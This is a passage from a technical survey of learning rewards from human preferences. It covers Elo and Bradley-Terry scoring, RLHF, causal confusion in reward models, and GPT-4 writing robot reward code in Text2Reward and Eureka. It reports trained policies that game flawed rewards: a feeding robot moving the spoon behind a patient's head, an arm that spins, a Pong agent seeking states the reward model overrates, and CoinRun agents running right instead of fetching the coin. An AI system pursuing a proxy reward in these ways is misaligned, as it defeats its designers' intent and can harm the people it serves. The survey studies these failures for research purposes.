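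Computing each pair takes time and keeps the person waiting, so Bıyık and Sadigh generate questions in batches of ten. The ten individually best pairs tend to be nearly identical, so one of their methods starts with a larger pool, finds the two most similar pairs, discards the less informative one and repeats until ten remain. The guarantee weakens to thirty times as many questions, but only because the proof assumes that nine of every ten questions remove nothing. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık and Anari, 2024) later avoided similar pairs by using determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets.

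Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in the volume formula. Its two expectations always add up to 1, so the smaller can never exceed one half. Two identical clips reach this maximum, because everyone picks each of them half the time, but the answer reveals nothing. In practice the search usually settles on some other pair, but that pair can still be very hard to judge. A household robot might ask whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Their alternative maximises the expected information from the answer:

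$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The formula subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer from the robot's. For identical clips this is $1 - 1 = 0$. If half the plausible weights make A the clear winner and the other half make B the clear winner, it is $1 - 0 = 1$, the most information one choice can give. Users found these questions easier, both in simulation and with a real robot arm, and the robot learned faster. The same approach provides a stopping rule, in which each question has a penalty and the robot stops asking when no question is worth more than its penalty.

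Learning the exact weights is not always worthwhile, since many different weights may produce the same driving. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites evidence that methods aimed mainly at reducing uncertainty about the weights can choose poor questions, for this or related reasons. All of these methods assume that someone has already chosen the features. When a language model writes the reward, the reward's terms change from one candidate to the next, and evaluators can see only what the trained policies do, so it is harder to construct an ideal pair of behaviours for them to compare.

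### Summed reward or regret

The method has to assume something about what people are comparing. Most work assumes that they add up the reward within each clip and tend to prefer the higher sum, or *partial return*. Knox and colleagues propose instead that people judge *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

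$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward obtainable from state $s$ onwards. Suppose a robot loses one point per step and starts five steps from its goal, so $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) = -5$. Two steps towards the goal give a sum of −2 and leave three steps to go, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. Two steps away also give −2 but leave seven, so the regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. Partial return treats the clips as equal, though almost anyone would prefer the first.

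The difference can matter a lot in driving. Knox and colleagues describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first because it contains no damage. The models also differ when luck affects the outcome, as when a driver makes the bad decision to overtake on a blind bend but meets nobody.

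Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards stated in dollars, and asking them to compare short clips. They removed participants who failed a comprehension test or preferred crashing into a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction error was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss.

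Regret therefore fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. A score of 0.57 is roughly equivalent to giving the person's actual answer a 57 per cent chance each time. Ties explain part of the poor scores, since no model can score below 0.69 on a tie. The choice of model had larger effects on the rewards learned from the answers. The regret model more often led to near-optimal behaviour when the sets of answers were small, and both models led to it when the sets were large. However, partial return did so only after the researchers had collected extra pairs to help it, and had otherwise done worse than acting at random.

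One cause of such failures is that adding the same amount to every step's reward does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher sum. If the reward per step goes from −1 to +1, the comparisons stay the same, but the best policy now avoids the goal to keep collecting points. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers the more general mistake of treating answers based on regret as if they were based on summed reward. An algorithm that does so learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and uses this as the reward.

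These results may not carry over fully to tacit judgements. The participants knew the exact reward when they answered, whereas a passenger has no stated reward to work from. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour, which is less likely where they lack expertise. Designers can avoid some of the problem by showing whole rollouts from the same starting point, because the two models make the same predictions when both rollouts run to the end of the task and actions have predictable results.

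Another approach is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried this in similar grid games. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret moved their answers towards whichever number they saw. Real evaluators could not have this help, because calculating the numbers requires the reward the designer is trying to learn. Training people to calculate one of the numbers themselves also had a clear effect, with ten people in each group. When these people moved to a new game, training in partial return still worked but training in regret did not, probably because regret is tiring to calculate.

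Rewording the question takes much less effort but is less reliable. In groups of nine, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers modestly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes moved people towards regret instead. Closer agreement with a model also doesn't guarantee a better reward. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers led to good behaviour less often than the rewards learned from untrained people's answers.

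Training evaluators has another drawback when the criterion is tacit. A passenger who has learned to score a drive by a rule may stop using her own judgement, which was the reason for asking her. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe such answers as survey measurements, which depend on the question as well as on the person's preferences. They cite studies in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement because they knew their answers would train a system.

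### Whether people know their reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can accurately explain their own judgements, so asking evaluators why they preferred a clip may not recover the missing reason. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a judgement by drawing on shared ideas about what would plausibly cause it. In several of their studies, outside observers who guessed at the causes gave much the same explanations as the participants.

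Critics replied that this claim was too broad. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, argued that researchers should ask when people have access to their reasons, not whether they do. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, held that people report accurately on what they are attending to at the time, but less accurately when they explain themselves afterwards. The stockings are also an extreme case, because the shoppers had no real difference to report. An evaluator who marks a car down for leaving the road almost certainly knows why. Evaluators' reasons are more doubtful when two competent drives differ in many small ways. If Polanyi was right that people rely on such details without attending to them, their reports should be least accurate in these cases.

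This matters for Hazra and colleagues' method, which passes the aspects that evaluators tick to the language model that revises the reward. Suppose an evaluator prefers a drive because its braking is gentle but ticks lane-keeping. The model may then rewrite a lane term that was already fine. The tick may also add little information, because a language model trained on human writing already has shared ideas about good driving, of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described. A mistaken reason wastes a candidate reward and its training run, but the damage is limited because a new reward is kept only if people prefer the driving it produces.

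Designers can check an evaluator's stated reasons against the evaluator's choices. For example, they can show two versions of the same drive that differ only in braking, and see whether the choice matches the stated reason. They can also randomly swap the left and right clips, so that a preference for one side of the screen is not mistaken for a preference for a driver.

### When evaluators disagree

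The choice formula has a parameter for error but assumes that everyone shares a single reward. If half the passengers always prefer the quick drive and half always prefer the smooth one, the pooled answers look the same as those of one person who cannot tell the drives apart. A model fitted to the pooled answers will give both drives the same reward, even though every passenger prefers one of them.

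Pooling also hides how much each side cares. Suppose six passengers slightly prefer the quick drive, but it makes the other four sick. The quick drive wins six votes to four, just as it would if those four had barely minded. Ratings would preserve some of this difference, but only if the passengers used the scale in similar ways.

With three or more drives, there may be no ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. One passenger ranks them quick, smooth, cautious; another ranks them smooth, cautious, quick; and a third ranks them cautious, quick, smooth. Two passengers then prefer quick to smooth, two prefer smooth to cautious, and two prefer cautious to quick. Any method that gives each drive one score must contradict at least one of these majorities, even though each passenger is consistent.

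Researchers need to record who gave each answer, show the same pair to several people, and show some pairs to the same person twice to tell disagreement from carelessness. If the passengers repeat their own answers while the group stays split, the split is a matter of taste that more answers will not remove. The designer can then train a separate policy for each group or decide how much weight each group gets. Jeon and colleagues consider the ethics of combining preferences an open problem. They also warn against leaving everything to the user. Adapting to personal taste may be fine for a home robot, but the designers of a car may need to fix some constraints in advance, whatever its passengers prefer.

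## Turning comparisons into scores and learned rewards

A training procedure can't maximise a list of answers such as "A was better than B" until someone converts it into numbers. Most methods use the same formula for this, whether they score whole policies or single moments of driving.

### Bradley-Terry and Elo

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in which every competitor has a strength $s$, and A beats B with probability

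$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

A competitor's chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength. Equal competitors each win half the time, a competitor with a lead of 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 3 wins 95 per cent. Jeon and colleagues' formula for human choices reduces to this one when the person has two options.

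The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, uses the same curve on another scale. If A and B have ratings $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\rho_B - \rho_A)/400}}$$

Since $10^x = e^{x \ln 10}$, dividing Elo ratings by $400/\ln 10 \approx 174$ turns them into Bradley-Terry strengths.

The two systems differ in how they arrive at the numbers. A Bradley-Terry fit takes all the results at once and finds the strengths that make them most probable. Elo goes through the results one at a time and adjusts the ratings after each:

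$$\rho_A \leftarrow \rho_A + K\,(f - E_A)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if A wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if A loses. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The difference $f - E_A$ is the slope of the log-probability of the result with respect to $s_A$, so each update moves the strengths towards values that would have made the result more likely. Hazra and colleagues use this rule to turn their evaluators' choices into fitness scores, with $K = 32$ and a starting rating of 1500.

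Suppose two new policies, both rated 1500, are compared. Each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains $32 \times 0.5 = 16$ points and moves to 1516, while the loser drops to 1484. If a policy rated 1600 is compared with one rated 1500, its expected score is 0.64. It gains about 12 points if it wins, loses about 20 if it is beaten, and loses between 4 and 5 if they tie.

Elo ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and each wins five of ten comparisons. If A wins the first five and B the last five, B finishes about 50 points ahead, although a Bradley-Terry fit to the same ten results rates them equal. Chess players improve and decline, so it makes sense for recent games to count more. A trained policy doesn't change, so the order in which people judged it has no bearing on its quality.

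Refitting removes the dependence on order, but ratings based on few comparisons remain very uncertain. If A beats B in six comparisons out of ten, the best estimate puts A 70 points ahead, with a 95 per cent interval from about 150 points behind to 290 ahead. In the driving study, ten evaluators each judged 20 pairs per generation, and each generation added 16 policies. Even if every pair had consisted of two new policies, each policy would have appeared in only 25 comparisons on average. Its rating would then be uncertain by about 135 points either way, assuming equally good opponents of known strength. More comparisons do not fully remove the uncertainty if $K$ stays at 32, because each new result still moves the rating, which fluctuates by about 50 points around its true value. A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4 per cent of the time and would take several thousand comparisons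 to establish.

Ratings are also meaningful only within the pool of comparisons that produced them. A policy rated 1600 in one search may be worse than a policy rated 1500 in another. Hazra and colleagues therefore paired the best policies from different methods with each other before comparing their Elo ratings.

### Scoring policies, fitting weights or training a network

Elo ratings score whole policies, showing which ones people prefer but not why. They cannot score a policy that nobody has judged. To score new behaviour without asking people again, a designer has to fit a reward function to the comparisons.

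The simplest way is to give each named feature a weight. Let $\phi_A$ list the total amount of each feature in rollout A. The strength of the rollout is then the weighted sum $w^\top \phi_A$, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top(\phi_A - \phi_B)}}$$

Statisticians call this logistic regression. In the earlier example, car A covers 900 metres with no hard stops, and car B covers 1,000 metres with forty. A third car, C, covers 950 metres with ten. If passengers split evenly between A and C, ten hard stops must offset 50 metres of progress, or five metres each. If 73 per cent prefer A to B, the difference in strength is 1, which gives a reward of 0.01 per metre minus 0.05 per hard stop, a formula that anyone can read and question.

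The fit can only assign weights to the features it receives. Car B also followed other vehicles closely. If this was what bothered the passengers, but following distance is not among the features, the fit still penalizes the hard stops. A policy trained on the resulting reward could learn to brake gently and keep tailgating.

A neural reward model replaces the weighted sum with a network that takes raw sensor values or images as input. It can respond to tailgating that is visible in the images, even if nobody thought to name it. But the designer no longer has a short list of weights to check.

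### Learning a reward during training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this approach to modern reinforcement learning. Earlier systems of the same basic kind assumed a weighted sum of hand-coded features and handled small discrete problems or movements with four degrees of freedom. Theirs handled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, as well as Atari video games with no hand-made features. Three processes run in parallel:

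1. The policy acts in the simulator, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from these rollouts and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks one, declares a tie or answers that the clips are not comparable, in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, and its updated predictions go back to the first process.

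The reward model $\hat r$ gives a number for each observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. Adding these numbers up over a clip gives its strength, so the predicted chance that the person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss

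$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1)\Big]$$

where the sum runs over all recorded answers. The pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1, 0)$ if the person chose the first clip, $(0, 1)$ if she chose the second and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. If the predicted totals are 2 and 1, the model gives the first clip a 73 per cent chance. The loss is 0.31 if the person agrees and 1.31 if she doesn't, so a disagreement changes the network more.

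People sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This keeps every predicted probability above 5 per cent and limits the effect of a single mistake. They trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, averaged their predictions, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Choosing pairs this way worsened performance on some tasks. They also prevented episodes from ending early, such as when a robot falls over, because an early ending reveals information about the task.

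With 700 human answers per task, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Each task had only one run with human answers, and for two tasks those answers came from one of the researchers. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy beat one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that the method did not work at all on Qbert and Breakout.

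The researchers also tried collecting all the answers at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on endlessly. Leike and colleagues explain that the policy keeps reaching situations for which the reward model has received no feedback. The model may overestimate the reward in these situations, and training then steers the policy towards them.

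### The backflip

The best-known demonstration used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. The training also used about 70 hours of simulated experience.

For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints the code, which amounts to

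$$R = b\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,v + 0.05\,x)$$

where $b$ is the speed at which the robot rolls backwards, $h$ its height and $x$ its backward speed. The term $v$ multiplies the action at each joint by that joint's velocity and adds up the results, so it rewards pushing each joint in the direction it is already moving. This reward also produced a backflip, but OpenAI describes it as "a lot less elegant" than the learned one. The formula has no term for the landing, and "elegant" is the kind of word that designers struggle to turn into one.

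The comparison is informal, because the researchers gave the 900 answers themselves, also judged which backflip looked better, and report no ratings from outsiders. It still shows that a person can convey a movement by choosing between clips at least as quickly as an expert can write a rough formula for it. In an example closer to driving, about 1,300 comparisons trained a policy to keep level with other cars in the racing game Enduro instead of passing them, though changes in the background scenery disrupted this behaviour.

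Most present-day reward modelling comes from this work. Other researchers soon applied the same loss to pairs of texts, first for summaries and later for chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and the method became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In robotics, researchers have moved from training a new reward model for each task towards training large models meant to work on many tasks.

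### Accurate models that reward the wrong behaviour

A reward model can predict people's choices very well and still be a poor target for training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how this happens in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They added noise to an expert policy to make rollouts of varying quality, and used a known true reward to decide each comparison. They then trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs and used that model to train a policy. Accuracy in the table is measured on pairs held out from training.

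| Task | Accuracy of reward model | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learning algorithm did well when trained on the true reward, so it did not cause the failure. The reward model scored the bad policies higher than the good ones. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the reward model scored 277 under that model but −27 under the true reward. The policy trained on the true reward scored 124 under the model and 129 under the true reward.

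In most of the feeding rollouts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further in that direction nearly always coincided with a better result, so the network learned to reward the direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The trained robot carried the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head. In the reaching task, good rollouts happened to involve slightly faster joint movement, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Tien and colleagues use the term *causal confusion* for a model's reliance on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data.

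Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, helped greatly in the reaching task. It did not help in feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward needs. Simulated human errors made the policies much worse, but accuracy on held-out pairs stayed high. One model with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5 per cent that had trained on less data. A designer therefore cannot choose between reward models by accuracy alone, and has to train a policy on each to see how it behaves.

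Missing information did even more harm. In a separate feeding experiment, policies succeeded 97 per cent of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4 per cent of the time when it could not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information harmed reward learning far more than skill learning.

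These results are close to a worst case, since all the comparisons came before policy training. Christiano and colleagues kept asking for new comparisons as the policy changed, which gives people a chance to mark down failures such as the spoon behind the head. Tien and colleagues consider this a promising remedy but explored it only briefly. They also tried penalising the policy for straying from the training data, and performance got worse.

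A policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward function is correct and readable. In the video game CoinRun, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level during training, and policies can learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects this with confused reward models, since in both cases the data fit more than one goal.

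### General-purpose robot reward models in 2026

Liang and colleagues trained a model called Robometer on more than a million recordings to score tasks and robots that are not in its training data. The recordings cover 21 types of robot and include human videos, simulations and many failed attempts. Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. Given a written instruction and a video, it estimates for each frame how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the instruction carried out better.

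The training loss is the sum of the errors on progress, success and preference. Besides the automatic comparisons with failures and partly reversed recordings, the system pairs videos of two different tasks and supplies the instruction for only one, so that doing the wrong task well gets no reward. Unlike in the 2017 method, the preference is a separate output, and the robot trains on the progress estimate. The comparisons affect that estimate indirectly, through the network that both outputs share.

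Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 recordings from three institutions, none of which had appeared in its training data. Kendall's τ between Robometer's ranking of attempts and the true ranking was 0.31 when the model trained on progress alone, 0.54 when comparisons were added, and 0.64 when failed attempts were added as well. The best earlier model, RoboReward-4B, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so more of its lead comes from the data than from the method.

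The researchers also used Robometer to improve a pretrained policy on a real robot arm. Success on a simple task rose from 20 to 85 per cent within 45 minutes, compared with 55 per cent using RoboReward, which often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer but stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so chance may explain part of the gap between 85 and 55 per cent.

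Robometer cannot detect contact forces or whether a grip is secure until the consequences are visible, and it may miss rare kinds of failure. Its progress labels also rise as steadily for a clumsy success as for a graceful one.

### Explicit and learned rewards compared

Hazra and colleagues claim that their written rewards need far less data than a learned reward model. They used 1,400 human judgements over seven generations. For the learned reward model, they cite a video-classification network trained on Kinetics, a dataset of 650,000 clips. For learning from demonstrations, they cite a self-driving dataset with more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 20 cars.

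Neither dataset shows how many comparisons a reward model needs. Kinetics is used to train networks to name the action in a video, and the driving dataset is used to train them to predict how traffic will move. Hazra and colleagues argue that a reward model must be large because it has to process video, but their own reward programs use named variables such as speed and distance, which a small network could also take as input. They did not test how well a reward model trained on their 1,400 judgements would perform.

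The 2017 experiments are better evidence, and they don't support a large difference. Christiano and colleagues needed 700 comparisons for each standard robotics task, 900 for the backflip and 5,500 for each Atari game. Their method has a clearer advantage in human time, because people answered in three to five seconds. With clips of 30 to 40 seconds, 1,400 comparisons take about 12 to 16 hours of viewing, even if both clips play side by side. But the tasks differ too much for this comparison to show that learned rewards need less data. A two-second clip is enough to judge part of a backflip but may be too short to show whether a car drives considerately.

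Both approaches also rely on data that these counts leave out. The written rewards draw on the text GPT-4 learned from, and Robometer draws on its million recordings and a pretrained model. Searching for a written reward also takes far more computing. Seven generations of 16 driving policies, with each generation taking about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors, come to roughly 5,600 processor-hours. Christiano and colleagues train one policy alongside its reward model, and for an Atari game they put the cost at about $25 for computing and $36 for human labour.

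That extra work gives some protection against causal confusion. In the written-reward search, people judge policies already trained on the candidate reward. A reward that sends the spoon behind the patient's head would produce a visibly bad rollout and a low rating, however sensible its code looked. A reward model trained only on earlier comparisons gets no such ratings of the policies it produces.

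Written rewards are easier to read than learned ones, though learned rewards can sometimes be interpreted too. Tien and colleagues traced the spinning arm to joint speed by measuring how strongly each input affected the predicted reward. Their network had two layers of 64 to 128 units each and a short list of inputs with known meanings, and they already knew that something had gone wrong. The same analysis would be much harder to interpret for a four-billion-parameter network that reads video. In a reward program, a designer can find a bonus for joint speed and delete it before any training.

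In principle, learned rewards have the advantage for criteria that have no name, since a network can respond to anything its inputs contain. The backflip suggests that this works for some movements, but the scratching task shows that it can fail even when the inputs contain all the necessary information. A proper scratch involves touching the right spot, moving far enough from the previous point of contact and not pressing too hard. The reward model received all of this, but more data, a larger network and error-free comparisons did not get it to learn the combination. Success rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added a single input, "scratched", which recorded whether the robot had made the movement correctly, using a definition that somebody first had to work out and write down.

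## Language models that write reward code

Definitions like the one for a proper scratch take time and expertise to write, so researchers have had language models draft them. The model reads a description of the task and returns a reward program, rather than controlling the robot itself. In most of these systems, a standard learning algorithm then uses that program to train a policy.

### What goes in and what comes out

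Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, print the whole prompt that they gave GPT-4 for a robot arm. It contains:

- The task in a sentence or two, such as picking up a cube and lifting it by 0.2 metres.
- The variables and functions that the program may use, laid out as short Python definitions. They include the gripper's position, the speed of each joint and a function that checks whether the gripper holds an object.
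- Advice on what such rewards usually contain: the distance from gripper to object, the gap between the object's present and desired state, and a penalty on large actions. The prompt also suggests rewarding the task in stages.
- The required format, a function that returns one number. GPT-4 has to explain the task in words before writing it.

For the cube, GPT-4 wrote a program that amounts to

$$R = -0.4\,d + 0.2\,g - 0.4\,|z - h| + 0.1\max(0,\, z - h) - 0.01\,\|a\|$$

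Here $d$ is the distance from gripper to cube, $g$ is 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise, $z$ is the cube's height, $h$ is the goal height of 0.2 metres, and $\|a\|$ is the size of the action.

A designer can find flaws in this program before any training. The cube's centre starts 0.02 metres above the table. Holding it there gives a reward of about 0.13 per step, and holding it at the goal height gives 0.2. Lifting the cube therefore adds only 0.07 to the reward, while grasping it adds 0.2. A comment in the code describes the fourth term as maintaining the goal height, but the term keeps growing as the cube rises past the goal. This does little harm because the third term outweighs the fourth. As with the hand-written driving reward, the terms are sensible but their weights are doubtful.

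Xie and colleagues also tried adding the expert's reward for the most similar task in their library to the prompt. GPT-4 then split the cube task into stages. The policy earns up to 1 for reaching the cube, 1 more for holding it and, only while holding it, up to 1 more for lifting it. Once the cube is up and the arm is still, the reward jumps to 5. The 5 for success and the 1 for a grasp match the expert's reward for a related task, Pick Cube. GPT-4's reward for Pick Cube instead uses 2.25 and 0.25, which are the expert's values for the lifting task. GPT-4 probably copied these values from the example in its prompt, although Xie and colleagues take the changed weights in Pick Cube as a sign that language models can tune weights.

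Some programs do not run at first. Feeding the error messages back to GPT-4 cut the error rate from 10 per cent to nearly zero.

### Templates and free code

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the model less freedom. Their system calls GPT-4 twice. The first call fills in a plain-English template that describes the robot's motion, by choosing among listed options and supplying numbers. The second turns this description into calls to ready-made reward functions. Every reward has the form

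$$R(s, a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s, a, \psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures the gap between the robot's state and a target $\psi_i$, $n_i$ turns the gap into a penalty that is never negative, and $w_i$ is a weight. The researchers wrote the terms, and GPT-4 sets only the targets and weights. To make a four-legged robot stand taller, GPT-4 might set a target body height of 0.5 metres and a weight of 2. With a simple distance penalty, a body height of 0.3 metres gives a reward of −0.4, and 0.5 metres gives 0.

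This system does not train a policy. A planner keeps recomputing the best next actions in simulation, so users see the result at once and can correct it. In one demonstration, four successive instructions got the robot to stand on two legs and moonwalk. The system solved 90 per cent of 17 tasks for this robot and a robot hand, compared with 50 per cent for a system in which the model called ready-made movements instead of writing rewards. Without the first call, the code often lacked a necessary step. For example, it rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle.

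Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their system struggles with goals that are hard to put into language, such as "walk gracefully". They suggest letting people show a video instead. The preset reward terms are also restrictive, since a reward cannot change over time.

Xie and colleagues let GPT-4 write reward functions as any Python program. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as, or better than, policies trained on rewards written by experts. In one of the two benchmarks, a version of Yu and colleagues' prompt adapted for policy training worked on only two of the seven tasks. That prompt represents each object as a single point, which doesn't work for tasks such as pushing a chair.

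In a door-opening task, one generated reward beat the expert's partly because it left out the final stage of steadying the door. This made the policy easier to learn and training faster, but someone who wants the door to stop moving might prefer the expert's version.

Xie and colleagues had no expert reward for six movements of simulated one-legged and four-legged robots, so they watched 100 rollouts of each movement and judged 94 to 100 per cent successful. They checked whether the robot had done the movement, such as a flip or a leg wave, but did not rate how well it moved.

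### Revising the code after comments

A first draft may fail because the reward is too hard to learn from, or because the instruction was incomplete. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens a cabinet by the edge of the door when the user would have preferred the handle. After training, their system shows the user a video of the policy and its learning curve, but no code. The user describes what happened and what should change. The next prompt to GPT-4 contains the old program, the description and the advice, with an instruction to identify missing or wrong steps.

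The researchers tried this on Stack Cube, in which the arm has to put one cube on another, let go and leave it standing. When the prompt for the first program included an example, up to two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent. The gain was smaller when the prompt had no example. Each condition had only three starting programs, and the researchers wrote the comments themselves. They compared the revised programs with the first attempts and with the expert's reward, but not with second attempts made without comments, so part of the gain may come from trying again.

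Success in Stack Cube is easy to define, so the comments helped a policy learn a task whose goal was already clear. The other experiment comes closer to a tacit judgement. The researchers asked for a reward that would make the four-legged robot, Ant, lie down, without saying which way up. After seeing the first policy, the user commented that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the policy trained on the revised code lay as intended. The user noticed the missing requirement only when the robot violated it, but could then state it in a few words. This is a single case, and a viewer who dislikes a movement but can't say why has nothing useful to put in the comment.

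### Eureka's search

Ma and colleagues replaced the commenting user with an automatic search. Eureka's prompt contains the task description, the environment's source code without any existing reward, and general advice on format. The search then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each program that runs, and the fitness formula $F$ scores each policy.
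3. The program with the highest score goes back into the prompt, together with a text summary of its training and a request for improved versions.
4. After five rounds, the search returns the best program from any round.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, producing up to 400 candidate rewards. They trained the policies in a fast simulator that runs on graphics processors. Writing 16 programs at a time also protects against faulty code. If 70 per cent of programs failed to run, the chance of all 16 failing would be $0.7^{16}$, or about 0.3 per cent.

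The text summary is called *reward reflection*. Each program must return its reward components as well as their total, so the system can record every component and the fitness score at intervals during training. Suppose a robot hand has to turn an object. Over ten checkpoints, the proximity component climbs from 0.3 to 0.9, the rotation component stays near 0.02, and the success rate stays at zero. The component values suggest that the hand has learned to approach the object but gets too little reward for the first few degrees of rotation, which the success rate alone would not show. The next program could therefore reward small rotations more.

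Ma and colleagues' second reason for recording the components is that a reward may work with one learning algorithm and fail with another, as Booth and colleagues found. The record shows how well the algorithm in use could raise each component.

The object-turning reward from the first section illustrates the possible edits. In the first version, as printed, one component is the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object, which rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away. The revised version replaces this component with a term that shrinks as the distance grows, makes the rotation term steeper, and adds the penalty on spinning. The edits correct the mistake in the distance component but introduce another, because the new penalty gets weaker as the object spins faster.

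### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym simulator and 20 from a benchmark of two-handed manipulation. They compared Eureka's rewards with the original ones, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed the researchers' on 83 per cent of the tasks, with a mean normalised improvement of 52 per cent. In the detailed results, Eureka's rewards matched or beat the researchers' on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. That is 24 out of 29, or 83 per cent, so Ma and colleagues appear to have counted ties as wins.

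The benchmarks' developers had tuned the training settings to suit the expert rewards, which favoured the experts. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its reward from hundreds of candidates using the same formula used in the final comparison, while each expert reward was a single fixed program.

Several further experiments show which parts of the method mattered:

- Without reward reflection, GPT-4 saw only the fitness scores. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 per cent, and the loss was much greater for the more complex robots.
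- Writing 32 programs in one round gave worse results than two rounds of 16, on both sets of tasks.
- With the weaker model GPT-3.5, scores fell but still matched or exceeded the experts' on most Isaac Gym tasks.
- A version of Yu and colleagues' template method kept up on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but fell far behind on complex ones. It did so even though Ma and colleagues built its preset terms from parts of the expert rewards where they could.

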